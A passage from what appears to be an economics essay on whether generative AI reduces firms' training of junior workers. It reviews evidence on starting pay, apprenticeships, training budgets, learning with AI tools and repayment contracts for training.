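In the running example, lessons take up 8/60 of the trainee's working time, and the instructor costs $12,000. If AI reduces what she could produce to y (in thousands of dollars), the firm breaks even at a wage of

W₀ = (52/60)y − 12

| What the trainee could produce ($000) | Break-even wage ($000) | What the firm does if the wage floor is 35 |
|---|---|---|
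| 60 | 40 | Trains her |
| 57 | 37.4 | Trains her for less pay |
| 54.2 | 35 | Trains her at the floor |
| 50 | 31.3 | Does not train her |

When a trainee's output falls, starting pay falls first, and by a larger percentage than output, because the instructor costs as much as before. If output falls by 5 per cent, from 60 to 57, the break-even wage falls by 6.5 per cent. Once pay reaches the wage floor, firms cut training places if output falls further. Some firms will reach the floor before others, so starting pay and the number of junior jobs can fall at the same time.

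Starting pay can also rise when firms stop training. Suppose a new worker could produce 50 in ordinary work but would once have earned 40 as a trainee. A firm that no longer trains her might still hire her at 50, so stable starting pay doesn't prove that firms are still training.

Lower starting pay doesn't prove that juniors are paying for training. Pay may also fall because customers are buying less of what the occupation produces, rival employers are making fewer offers, or firms are hiring people who will work for less. Weak demand should hold down experienced workers' pay too, whereas trainees in Becker's model accept lower pay now in return for higher pay later.

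Weak demand can also cause a fall in young people's employment similar to the recent one. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* applies today's exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. In the industries now rated most exposed, young people's employment fell by about 15 per cent in the first period and 18 per cent in the second, relative to other industries and older workers, compared with 16 per cent in the recent period. Older workers in those industries also lost jobs in both recessions, but they haven't this time.

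### Little change in payroll records

In the ADP payroll data, firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious relationship between AI exposure and the real starting pay of young new hires. Older hires' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs, for older workers as well as young ones. All these differences are small compared with the gap in employment.

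Wages for new hires behave as they would if custom set a floor under them. *Downward Rigidity in the Wage for New Hires* (Hazell and Taska, 2025) tracked the wages that employers posted for the same jobs over time. Posted wages rarely changed and almost never fell. They rose strongly when unemployment fell but did not drop when unemployment rose.

Inflation gradually lowers the real value of a wage floor of this kind. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, an employer who leaves a posted wage unchanged for three years has cut it by about 8 per cent in real terms. Starting pay could therefore fall noticeably behind prices without any employer announcing a cut.

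The ADP figures also leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and stock, which make up the largest share of pay in the high-income jobs most exposed to AI. A firm that dropped its signing bonus for graduates would show no change in base pay.

### A fall in advertised and estimated starting pay

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, did find a fall in entry-level pay. They used the career histories of 138 million American workers, which the data company Revelio assembled mainly from online professional profiles. They ranked firms by how exposed their mix of occupations was to AI just before ChatGPT's release, then compared the least exposed fifth with the rest. Starting pay at the more exposed firms fell by 6.3 per cent for juniors and 5.9 per cent for mid-level workers relative to the least exposed firms. Seniors' starting pay held steady or rose.

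Firms with few exposed jobs employ many cooks and drivers, while highly exposed firms employ many programmers and analysts. Azar and colleagues adjusted for industry and firm size, but pay for these occupations could have diverged after 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI.

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (2026) is a reworked version of the same paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The new version deals with part of this problem by comparing occupations within the same firm and year. It also accounts for remote work. It covers only knowledge-intensive service industries, and its data run to June 2026. The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with one at the 10th.

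| Measure of pay | Relative change since 2022 |
|---|---|
| Median pay in a government survey of employers, to 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages stated in job advertisements, to 2026 | −8.7% |
| Estimated starting pay, all positions, to 2026 | −10.8% |
| Estimated starting pay, junior positions | −7.5% |
| Estimated starting pay, mid-level positions | −3.2% |
| Estimated starting pay, senior positions | −1.8% (not statistically significant) |

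The 10.8 per cent fall for all positions is larger than the fall at any of the three levels, so it cannot be an average of them. Part of the overall fall may come from a shift towards lower-paid positions within exposed occupations, or from differences in how the estimates weight firms. The 7.5 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what happened to juniors.

Azar and colleagues' estimate from the government survey depends heavily on the extra weight they gave some occupations to make the more and less exposed ones comparable. Without those weights, the average effect since 2022 shrinks by about three-quarters, though it remains statistically significant. The survey shows no detectable change in employment, but it doesn't separate workers by age, so it could miss a fall among young workers.

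### Why the results differ

Revelio has actual starting wages for only some positions and estimates the rest with a model that uses details including the firm, job title, location and seniority. The model could overstate a fall by applying lower advertised wages to people hired without an advertisement. It could also miss pay cuts that firms made without changing job titles. Advertised wages need no such estimates and still fell by 8.7 per cent, so the model alone can't explain the result. But advertised wages are only what firms offered, while ADP's records show what they paid.

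A change in the mix of jobs employers fill can also move average pay, even if no job's wage changes. Hazell and Taska (2022), in slides on an earlier version of their study, gave the example of bankers and baristas. If baristas make up a larger share of hires, the average starting wage falls even though neither job pays less. The table shows how a change in the mix can create an apparent pay cut or hide a real one.

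| | Hires in the better-paid job | Hires in the lower-paid job | Average starting pay ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 at $70,000 | 50 at $50,000 | 60.0 |
| Fewer better-paid hires, same wages | 30 at $70,000 | 50 at $50,000 | 57.5 |
| Fewer lower-paid hires, all wages 5% lower | 50 at $66,500 | 25 at $47,500 | 60.2 |

Changes in the mix of new hires could have exaggerated the fall in pay in the Revelio data. In the first version of their paper, Azar and colleagues found that exposed firms had begun to hire less-educated juniors and mid-level workers, which would by itself lower average pay. But in the new version, adjusting for new hires' sex, race, education and experience reduces the estimated fall by only about 6 per cent.

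Average pay for young workers in the ADP data could rise without anyone getting a raise if firms mostly stopped hiring their lowest-paid beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why young software developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay for a time after ChatGPT's release.

US government records on new hires give a figure between the two. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that, among young people who kept a new job for at least a full quarter, earnings fell by about 2.7 per cent in exposed industries relative to the comparison groups. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 6 per cent to a slight rise. Starting pay in exposed jobs has probably fallen by a few per cent relative to other jobs, but the ADP data are also consistent with no fall.

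### Are juniors accepting less in return for training?

A pay cut of a few per cent covers little training. In the running example, a 7.5 per cent cut takes the trainee's wage from 40 to 37, which offsets a loss of about 6 per cent of what she could produce. If AI took over a third of her work, she would have to accept a cut of more than 40 per cent to offset the loss. If AI has already made much of juniors' work worthless, starting pay has fallen far too little to make up for it.

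The ages of the affected workers also fit poorly with the idea that they are accepting lower pay in exchange for training. Azar and colleagues found that pay fell for people of all ages in junior positions, with the largest estimated fall among those over 40. Workers over 40 have fewer years left to benefit from training, so they should be the least willing to accept lower pay for it. Weaker demand for their work, or fewer offers from other employers, is a more natural explanation.

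Some direct evidence suggests that job offers have become scarcer. Moves from one job straight to another fell by 2.8 percentage points a year in highly exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones, or 29 per cent of the earlier rate. People did not become significantly more likely to leave work for long periods. Whether workers left a firm also came to depend less on how well it paid.

Firms could be more willing to pay for training if workers change jobs less often, because they have longer to recover the cost. Firms may also be able to pay these workers less relative to their output. Azar and colleagues illustrate this with a standard formula that infers the gap between output and pay from how readily workers quit. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the formula implies that a worker paid $100 produced about $110 before ChatGPT and about $117 afterwards. But a wider gap gives firms a reason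 to train only if training widens it further, and the calculation doesn't test that.

### Is experience worth more?

Garicano and Rayo expect apprenticeships to survive if a trained worker produces much more than a novice who barely outperforms AI. Data on output are scarce, so economists have looked instead at how pay rises with experience.

*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (Scott Davis, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) compares the pay of entry-level and experienced workers in 205 occupations. In the median occupation, experienced workers earned 40 per cent more than entry-level workers. This experience premium was under 10 per cent for fast-food cooks and over 100 per cent for lawyers and credit analysts.

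Davis then asked whether AI-exposed occupations had faster wage growth after 2022, relative to the trend before the pandemic. Overall, exposure made no difference, but its relationship with wage growth varied with the experience premium. In an occupation with no premium, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure went with annual wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium the difference was −0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero, and at the 90th percentile it was +0.2 points. Davis concludes that AI replaces beginners' textbook knowledge but complements what experienced workers have learned on the job.

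Davis measured wage growth for each occupation as a whole, so the figures don't show that experienced workers' pay has risen faster than beginners' pay. A fall in junior hiring could produce the same pattern. Suppose an occupation pays beginners $50,000 and experienced workers $100,000. If beginners make up 30 per cent of its workers, average pay is $85,000. If their share falls to 29 per cent, average pay rises by 0.6 per cent to $85,500, though nobody has had a raise. That is equivalent to 0.2 percentage points a year for three years. In an occupation with no experience premium, a fall in the share of beginners would leave average pay unchanged.

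The same arithmetic may explain part of what happened in computer systems design. Since autumn 2022, employment there has fallen by 5 per cent while average weekly pay has risen by 16.7 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally.

Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, measured the return to experience more directly. They used about 656,000 wage reports from the Current Population Survey, from 2018 to June 2026. They measured experience as years since leaving school, so a 25-year-old graduate has about three. They estimated how much pay rises with each extra year of schooling or experience. They then compared how this changed after ChatGPT's release in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI and the quarter least exposed.

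In the exposed occupations, a year of schooling had raised pay by 7.5 log points (one log point is roughly 1 per cent). That return fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed occupations. The return to another year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for people with three years of experience, did not change significantly for those with fifteen, and fell by 0.12 log points for those with twenty-five. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI has made textbook knowledge easier to obtain and early practice more valuable, while some of what older workers know has become obsolete.

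Experience can become worth more because experienced workers earn more or because beginners earn less. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate that pay fell by 3.2 log points for someone with 16 years of schooling and 15 years of experience in an exposed occupation, relative to the least exposed ones. Their estimates for experience then imply the changes for other workers with the same schooling:

| Years since leaving school | Relative change in pay (log points) |
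|---|---|
| 0 | −5.9 |
| 3 | −5.1 |
| 10 | −3.7 |
| 15 | −3.2 |
| 25 | −3.5 |

On this calculation, experienced graduates' pay has fallen, but by less than beginners' pay, much as in the Revelio data, where junior pay fell most. The overall size of these falls is the least reliable part of the estimate, because the least exposed occupations include truck drivers and waiters, whose pay may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI. The study is better suited to measuring how much the gap between beginners and people with 15 years of experience has widened, which it puts at 2.7 log points. That would raise a pay advantage of 30 per cent to about 34 per cent.

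Even this modest change is uncertain. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced their main exposure measure with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, the early-career gain was much weaker. The return to experience late in a career may also have begun to shift before ChatGPT's release. The return to schooling fell sharply in the first year after the release, when AI tools were far weaker than today's, so it is harder to attribute the whole fall to AI.

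Selection could distort the early-career result in either direction. If firms became choosier about beginners, those they hired would earn more, and pay would seem to rise less with experience. If firms let weaker workers go during their first few years, pay would seem to rise more.

### Why pay is a rough guide to the expertise leverage ratio

The expertise leverage ratio compares workers' output, but pay can differ from output at both ends of a career. In Becker's general-skill example, a trained worker earns twice as much as a trainee but produces only a third more than the trainee could. When firms keep part of the return on training, the pay gap is instead smaller than the output gap. In the earlier example of wage compression, training raised output by 33 per cent but pay by only 17 per cent.

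The expertise leverage ratio also compares an expert with a novice who just outperforms AI, and the typical beginner in wage data may be well above or below that level. As AI improves, the ratio can fall while the pay gap widens. Suppose an expert produces and earns 100, a beginner earns 40, and AI alone produces 20. The expert earns 2.5 times as much as the beginner, and the ratio is about 5. If AI improves until it produces 50, the ratio falls to about 2. If beginners' pay also falls to 35 because firms need them less, the expert now earns almost 2.9 times as much. Experience would seem to be worth more, even though the expert had less knowledge left to sell.

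Today's experience premium also reflects what employers pay people who learned their work before generative AI, so it may be a poor guide to what expertise will be worth when today's juniors finish training.

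## Do firms that use AI train less, and do their juniors learn less?

A firm can hire fewer juniors and train each of them better, or hire as many as before and teach them less. Figures on hiring and pay may not show either change in training. Some surveys measure training directly, by counting apprentices and courses or adding up what firms spend. Their results are more mixed than the figures on junior hiring.

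### Apprenticeships at German firms that adopted AI

The most encouraging evidence comes from a yearly survey of about 3,000 German workplaces from 2019 to 2023, which Muehlemann (2025) used in *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training*. Among firms that trained apprentices, those that adopted AI and kept using it took on 14 per cent more new apprentices than expected from the trend at other firms.

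Firms that use AI are larger, pay more and are more likely to be growing, so simply comparing them with other firms would give a misleading estimate of AI's effect. Muehlemann therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that adopted AI with the change at firms that did not. Suppose one group of firms hired 20 apprentices in the year before it adopted AI and 22 two years later, while a group that never adopted AI went from 20 to 19. The estimated effect is three additional apprentices, assuming that adopters would also have hired one fewer without AI.

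Because firms adopted AI in different years, a regression that pools all the years can use firms that adopted in 2020 as the comparison group for firms that adopted in 2022, even though the earlier adopters may still be adjusting to AI. Muehlemann avoided this by using the "staggered" version of the method, comparing each year's adopters separately with firms that never used AI in the period and then averaging the estimates. Apprentice hiring had followed much the same trend in both groups before adoption, which supports the comparison but doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed similar without AI.

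The margin of error around the 14 per cent runs from about 5 to 24 per cent. The figure includes firms that cut back on apprentices but leaves out those that stopped training them altogether. Muehlemann checked separately whether adopters became less likely to train any apprentices, and found a fall of 1 percentage point that could easily be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with a fall of 4 points. If 30 of every 100 AI-using firms trained apprentices, a fall of that size would cancel out a 14 per cent rise in apprentices at each firm that still trained them.

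Courses for existing employees changed less. Around 60 per cent of other firms typically offered any, and adopters became about 4 percentage points more likely to do so. The share of employees who took part did not change significantly. Three years after adoption, the share of trainees who did highly skilled work had risen by 9.5 percentage points. This rise appears only from the second year, and the average change over all the years after adoption is not significant.

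Muehlemann's explanation is that AI creates work that needs new skills, and that German firms find it cheaper to train apprentices in these skills than to hire people who already have them. The state pays for apprentices' vocational schooling, and apprentices earn far less than trained workers. Wage compression and employment protection make it harder for rivals to poach them after training. American firms adopting the same technology would have fewer of these advantages, so the result may not hold in the United States.

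This finding may not apply to generative AI either. The survey asked about technologies such as deep learning and pattern recognition, and ChatGPT appeared only a year before the data end. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 had the largest increase in apprentices, about 34 per cent, and Muehlemann suggests that language models may be one reason. But the data follow these firms for only their first year with AI, and the share of AI users that offered apprenticeships fell from 34 per cent in 2022 to 12 per cent in 2023. The 2023 sample included only 181 AI users, and new ones were joining quickly, so neither figure reliably shows how generative AI affects training.

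AI users may also have hired apprentices because business was good. In 2023, 59 per cent of AI users reported growing sales, compared with 36 per cent of other firms. Muehlemann allowed for separate trends by industry and firm size, and sales did not grow significantly faster after adoption. Still, he doesn't attribute the 14 per cent strictly to AI, since a new manager who likes both technology and training would produce the same pattern.

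### Training budgets in Europe and the United States

Brunello, Rückert and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced Digital Technologies and Investment in Employee Training*, used a similar method and reached a gloomier result. Their data cover about 11,400 firms in 25 EU countries, the United Kingdom and the United States. Firms that adopted advanced digital technology between 2018 and 2023 spent less on training per employee than if they had followed the trend at firms without it. The shortfall was close to zero at first, then 11.3 per cent after two years and 13.8 per cent after three, or about €27 and €33 a year from a starting point of €238. The two- and three-year estimates are only marginally significant.

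"Advanced digital technology" is a broad category here that includes 3D printers, drones, robots and networked sensors. Brunello and colleagues split these technologies into two groups and found that the decline came from the group containing AI, online platforms, virtual reality and sensors. Robots, drones and 3D printers made little difference. The researchers did not estimate an effect for AI alone.

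The overall decline combines two opposite changes. Three years after adoption, firms were about 7 percentage points more likely to provide some training, from a base of 47 per cent, but those that did spent 17 per cent less per employee. Multiplying the two changes gives an overall fall of about 4 per cent, much less than the estimated 13.8 per cent. The estimates come from separate regressions on different sets of firms, so they needn't match exactly, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the larger figure.

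The German and international results conflict less than they seem to. In both, firms that adopted AI became somewhat more likely to train their employees. Muehlemann counted apprentices and people on courses, while Brunello and colleagues measured spending on training. A firm that replaced a few long courses with a short online one for everybody would appear to train more by Muehlemann's measure and less by Brunello's.

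Cheaper training might even explain the whole fall in spending. In the running example, a trainee who could produce only $50,000 gets no training, because the break-even wage of $31,300 is below the floor of $35,000. If AI did half the instructor's work, saving $6,000, the break-even wage would rise to $37,300. The firm would start training again while spending half as much per trainee as before.

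Brunello and colleagues think cost is only part of the explanation. In Italian data from 2010 to 2017, firms that cut their spending on training also tended to train a smaller share of their employees, though the data are too early to rule out savings from AI. They also estimated that technology and past spending on training both raised firms' output, but that past training added less at firms that had adopted the technology. These firms have less reason to pay for more training, even if no other firm would poach their staff. Training may add less because the tasks left to people need less skill, or because firms find it easier to hire people who already know the new technology than to teach their own staff.

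Workers in the jobs most open to automation get less training. According to Brunello and colleagues, *The effect of automation technology on workers' training participation* (Heß, Janssen and Leber, 2023) found that German workers whose jobs machines could take over were 15 percentage points less likely than others to take part in training. In a related chapter, summarised by ROA, a labour-market research centre in Maastricht, the same researchers and Silke Anger attribute most of a similar gap to differences in employers' financial support. An employer has little to gain from improving skills that a machine will soon replace, or from teaching general skills that would help these workers find other jobs. But some of these jobs may have needed less training all along, and the comparison covers workers of all ages, so it is only weak evidence about juniors.

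### Who offers training in AI, and who would pay for it?

Training in how to use AI differs from training for an occupation. A law firm can teach every associate to use a chatbot and still stop teaching them to negotiate. Recent American surveys mostly measure AI training.

In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed a representative sample of Americans about AI at work. Among employed respondents, 38 per cent considered training in AI tools important, but only 15.9 per cent said their employer offered any, according to *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a post on the bank's research blog. *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees* (Reese, 2026), a press release from the non-profit Jobs for the Future, reports that respondents to another national survey also complained of a lack of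 employer training.

The New York Fed also asked workers how much they valued the training. It asked those without it how much of their salary they would give up for an otherwise identical job that offered extensive AI training, and those with access to it how large a raise they would need to take an identical job without it.

| Share of salary | Workers without AI training: would give up | Workers with access: would need as a raise |
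|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% of workers | 26% of workers |
| Up to 10 per cent | 20% | 21% |
| More than 10 per cent | 19% | 53% |
| Median answer | 0 | 15% of salary |
| Average answer | 11.4% of salary | 24.2% of salary |

The median and the shares in the table are more useful than the average of 11.4 per cent, which is not believable as a measure of what people would typically give up. If 61 per cent of people would give up nothing and another 20 per cent at most a tenth of their pay, the remaining 19 per cent must have offered about half their pay on average to produce that figure. Hardly anyone would give up that much for a course on AI tools.

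Skill with widely sold AI tools is general, so in Becker's theory workers should pay for it through lower wages. Most appear unwilling to, but workers who would accept no pay cut may still value the skill. They can learn a good deal about a chatbot by using it or by taking one of the free courses that AI companies offer. Almost half of those who did not consider the training important said they didn't expect to use AI in their jobs. Respondents may also have imagined a permanent pay cut instead of a temporary one.

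The results for people who would give up pay fit the theory better. Younger workers and those in their first year with an employer were willing to give up more, as expected, since they have the longest time to collect the return. So were workers without degrees, who are much less likely to use AI at work and can least afford a pay cut.

Roughly a fifth of workers without training said they would give up more than a tenth of their pay for it. On a salary of $60,000, that is over $6,000 a year, much more than it costs to teach someone to use an AI tool. In the market Becker describes, firms would be eager to sell training at that price. Perhaps the workers wouldn't actually pay that much. Firms that pay everyone in a role the same may also have no way to charge only those who want the training, and workers can't easily check in advance what "extensive" training will involve.

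Workers who already have access to the training value it more. Liberty Street Economics suggests two reasons: people dislike losing something they have, and employers offer the training mainly in jobs where AI is most useful. If the second is right, the 24.2 per cent can't be taken as what other workers would gain.

Employers' own answers look somewhat better. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) reports on a New York Fed survey of firms in New York and northern New Jersey in August 2026. It found that 61 per cent of service firms and 51 per cent of manufacturers used AI. Of the firms using AI, just over a third of service firms and more than a fifth of manufacturers had retrained workers because of it, or about 21 per cent of all service firms surveyed and 10 per cent of all manufacturers.

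Retraining was much more common than laying people off, which only 4 per cent of AI-using service firms had done. About 15 per cent had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 13 per cent had hired more to help them use AI.

Most of this retraining helped people do their current jobs. Firms taught them to write prompts, automate repetitive tasks, keep data secure and check what the AI produced. Some hired consultants or ran workshops, while others relied on colleagues showing each other what worked. This training is cheap enough to give away, like the temporary-help firms' free word-processing courses, but the years of training that turn a junior into an engineer or an auditor are not. The amount of retraining is also small because only 17 per cent of workers used AI at the median service firm that had adopted it.

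### Does working with AI build skill?

Juniors may learn less even if firms spend as much on training as before. Most juniors learn by doing the work, and AI changes how much of it they do. But AI could also teach them faster than a busy senior would. To tell which is happening, researchers have to test juniors without the AI, because a junior with a good AI assistant can produce good work without having learned anything.

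Four studies do this. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed the customer-support agents whose productivity gains Garicano cites. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment with high-school students. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) tested programmers. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared doctors' colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced AI.

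| Study | People | Setting | Result with AI | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | Customer-support agents | Months of ordinary work | 15% more problems solved per hour | Still faster than before they had AI |
| Bastani and colleagues | High-school students | Maths practice, then an exam | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower than those of classmates who never had AI |
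| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers new to a software library | One short task, then a quiz | No significant gain in speed | Average quiz score of 50%, against 67% for those who never had AI |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced endoscopists | Routine work at clinics | Not part of this comparison | Detection rate down from 28.4% to 22.4% |

The customer-support study is the only one of the four in which people seem to have learned from AI. The assistant suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Novices gained the most from it, while the most skilled agents became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. During occasional system outages, agents who had used the assistant still dealt with customers more quickly than they had before it was introduced, and those who had used it for longer kept more of the gain, so they had evidently learned from its suggestions. But the outages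 were brief, and speed on familiar problems is a narrow measure of skill. Nobody tested whether these agents could handle a new kind of problem as well as people who had learned without an assistant.

In the experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students given a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT got more practice problems right but did worse in the exam than classmates who had practised with only their notes and textbooks. Many of them had asked the chatbot for the answers. The researchers assigned the tools at random, so differences between the students can't easily explain the result. However, trainees at work differ from schoolchildren revising for a test. A junior accountant has stronger reasons to learn, and usually has a supervisor who will ask how she got her figures.

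Shen and Tamkin's participants were more like juniors at work, since they were programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar library. Those with AI hardly saved any time, and afterwards they were worse at reading the code and finding errors in it. The experiment included only 52 people and tested them right after one short session. Those who had AI may catch up if they use the library every day for a year.

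The weakness it found matters because finding errors is much of the work that AI leaves to programmers. Singh and colleagues note that by 2026 AI was writing about three-quarters of the new code at Google and engineers were approving it. The share had been about half roughly six months earlier. A junior who joins such a team spends much more time approving code than writing it, but she may need to have written some to learn to approve it well.

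The colonoscopy study looked at whether experienced doctors lose skill after working with AI. It measured the detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. At four Polish clinics, after doctors had become used to working with AI, the rate in examinations done without it fell by 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate. The margin of error runs from under 2 points to over 10. This was a before-and-after comparison and not an experiment, so changes in the patients or in doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. If even half of it is due to AI, skills that took years to acquire can fade within months, and today's senior staff would become less able to teach juniors and to take over from AI.

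About half of the business leaders in a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey, also cited by Singh and colleagues, said they already saw people losing skills, and more than 60 per cent expected this to become a real threat within three to five years. These are impressions, and the leaders may have heard about the same studies.

Support agents seem to learn faster with AI, while the students and programmers learned more slowly. The results therefore don't give a single learning rate to put into the model by Friebel and colleagues, in which faster learning lets a firm manage with fewer juniors. One likely reason for the difference in learning is what people had to do with the AI's answer. Dozens of times a day, a support agent reads a suggestion, decides whether it suits the customer, and sees within a minute whether it worked. A student who copies an answer finishes the exercise without doing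 the work that would have taught her something.

### Tools and rules that protect learning

Bastani and colleagues tested this idea with a second group of students, who used a tutor built on the same language model. Teachers had supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes, and the researchers instructed it to give hints without revealing the answer. These students scored 127 per cent higher in practice than classmates without AI, and the harm to exam scores largely disappeared. But they did no better in the exam than classmates who had never used AI, a much weaker result than their practice scores would suggest.

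The programmers' results weakly support the same conclusion. Those who asked the AI to explain things, or questioned it about the code it had written, did better on the quiz than those who simply handed over the task. But the programmers chose how to use the AI, and those who were more curious or more able may have been more likely both to ask for explanations and to score higher. It is therefore uncertain how much the others would gain from copying them.

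An experiment by Poulidis and colleagues (2025), cited by Singh and colleagues, suggests that employers cannot rely on juniors to decide how much to use AI. Learners asked for too much help even when they understood how this would harm them later. Some employers have therefore set rules. Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they turn to AI. Other organisations make people handle a minimum number of cases before they get access, give access in stages, keep some work free of AI, or ask for a person's own judgement before showing the AI's. These rules are sensible given the experiments, but there is no evidence yet that they work over a whole apprenticeship.

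They also cost money, which again raises the question of who pays. Suppose the trainee in the running example gets an assistant that raises her output in the training year from $60,000 to $70,000. If she learns as much as before, everyone is better off. But suppose she relies on it so heavily that she learns less and later produces $75,000 a year instead of $80,000.

| | Pay in training year ($000) | Pay in each later year ($000) | Total after two years of trained work ($000) | Total after ten years of trained work ($000) |
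|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns without the assistant | 40 | 80 | 200 | 840 |
| Leans on the assistant | 50 | 75 | 200 | 800 |

Here, as in Becker's market, the worker pays for her training and later earns all that she produces. Ignoring interest, a trainee who uses the assistant breaks even after two years of trained work and loses 5 every year after that. She should prefer to learn without it, even at lower pay. A trainee who needs the money now, or who can't tell how much less she is learning, will choose the assistant.

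Her employer has little reason to stop her. If the skill is general and she will earn its full value wherever she works, she alone bears the loss. If a wage floor keeps the firm from passing the whole cost of her training on to her, it values her extra output this year more than her skill in ten years, especially if it expects her to leave. A firm that keeps its trainees for a long time and pays them less than they produce shares the later loss, so it has more reason to adopt a rule like Shell's. Juniors may therefore learn least from AI at the firms with the least reason to train them.

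How much the worker in the example loses by learning less depends on how she will work once trained. She loses nothing if she always has a good assistant to make up the missing 5, but a great deal if her value lies in catching the assistant's mistakes. The customer-support assistant is also from an earlier generation of AI, which advised people while they worked. Today's agents can finish many tasks alone, which leaves juniors with less to practise on.

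Researchers could find out fairly cheaply whether German apprentices learn less at firms that use AI, because apprentices there take examinations that their employers don't set. Researchers could link the results to surveys of which firms use AI, and compare apprentices in the same trade before and after their firm adopted it. This would add a measure of what apprentices learned to Muehlemann's count of how many there were, at least where the examination has to be done without AI.

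## Can contracts, levies or subsidies pay for general training?

In the running example, once AI has cut what a trainee could produce to $30,000 a year, the firm breaks even at a wage of $10,000 but can't pay less than $35,000. The firm can't recover the $25,000 difference after training, because rivals will pay her the full $80,000 she then produces, so someone else has to cover it.

| Arrangement | Who pays the $25,000 | Obstacle it reduces |
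|---|---|---|
| Repayment contract | The worker, later | She can't borrow |
| Non-compete clause | The worker, through lower pay later | Poaching |
| Levy | All firms, whether or not they train | Poaching |
| Industry consortium | The member firms | Poaching by other members |
| Subsidy | Taxpayers | The wage floor |
| University course with a student loan | The student, later | She can't borrow |

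Of the $25,000 gap, $12,000 is the instructor's fee and $13,000 is pay beyond what the trainee produces while she learns. Several real schemes cover teaching but not trainees' pay.

### Contracts that charge workers for leaving

Under a repayment contract, a worker who leaves before an agreed date owes the firm money. This lets the firm lend her money for training that she couldn't borrow elsewhere. Suppose it pays her 35 (in thousands of dollars) in the training year, then 67.5 instead of 80 for the next two years. She gives up 12.5 a year, which repays the 25 the firm lent her. Without the contract, she would leave for a job paying 80 as soon as the training ended. Under the contract, she would owe 25 if she left that day, and the debt falls to zero over the two years, so she repays the same total whether she stays or leaves. In Kellogg Insight, Rayo suggests a similar arrangement for apprentices,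 who would agree to work for less for an extended period after their training.

The best evidence comes from a large American trucking firm. *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training* (Hoffman and Burks, 2017) studied the firm's two- to three-week courses for beginners, which led to a commercial driving licence. A few weeks' pay wouldn't cover the cost of the course, so drivers could hardly have paid for it by accepting lower wages during training. Many would also have struggled to borrow. The median credit score in a subset of the drivers was 564, compared with 723 for the United States as a whole.

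At first the firm asked for nothing in return. In 2002 it introduced a contract under which new drivers owed $3,500 to $4,000 if they left within a year. Several years later it switched to an 18-month contract, with a charge that started at about $5,000 and fell by about $65 for each week worked. Some states took longer than others to approve the first contract, so Hoffman and Burks could compare drivers who joined at about the same time with and without it.

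Each contract reduced quitting by about 15 per cent. Under the 12-month contract, the effect was largest in the second half of the year, and quitting rose once the charge for quitting had expired. Drivers hired under the contracts were no more productive than those hired before, so the contracts don't seem to have attracted a different kind of driver.

The firm collected only about 30 per cent of what leavers owed, although it used collection agencies and reported people who didn't pay to credit agencies. At that rate, a firm whose trainee left owing 25 would get back 7.5 on average and lose 17.5. Most former drivers who answered a survey hadn't gone to a direct competitor. Of those who replied, 48 per cent had left trucking or were unemployed, and 12 per cent had moved to another long-haul job, but only a quarter of the drivers surveyed replied. The contracts may have protected the firm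 more against people who found they disliked the work than against poachers.

In Hoffman and Burks's simulations, the contracts raised the firm's profits but left drivers worse off than if they had received the same training without a contract. The simulations don't cover what would have happened if the firm had stopped training, which might have left drivers even worse off. The firm was already training thousands of people a year before it used contracts, so the study can't show whether contracts lead firms to train people they otherwise wouldn't.

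Employers of professionals use similar terms. Hoffman and Burks cite a sample of part-time MBA students, 87 per cent of whom had help with tuition. Of those who had help, 42 per cent had to stay with their employer for at least a year after the degree.

The main objection is that a debt traps a worker in a bad job. The Hechinger Report's *For would-be truck drivers, the road can be rough* describes interviews with 15 people who had gone through trucking companies' training programmes. Almost all had meant to finish their contracts but left early. One complained to the Iowa attorney general's office that he had been home for four days in four months, a quarter of what his contract promised. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but an employer that knows a worker can't afford to quit has less reason to treat her well. The contracts that Hoffman and Burks studied even charged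 drivers the firm had dismissed. Managers said this was to stop people from getting themselves fired, and that they didn't dismiss anyone to collect the money.

### What California and New York will still allow

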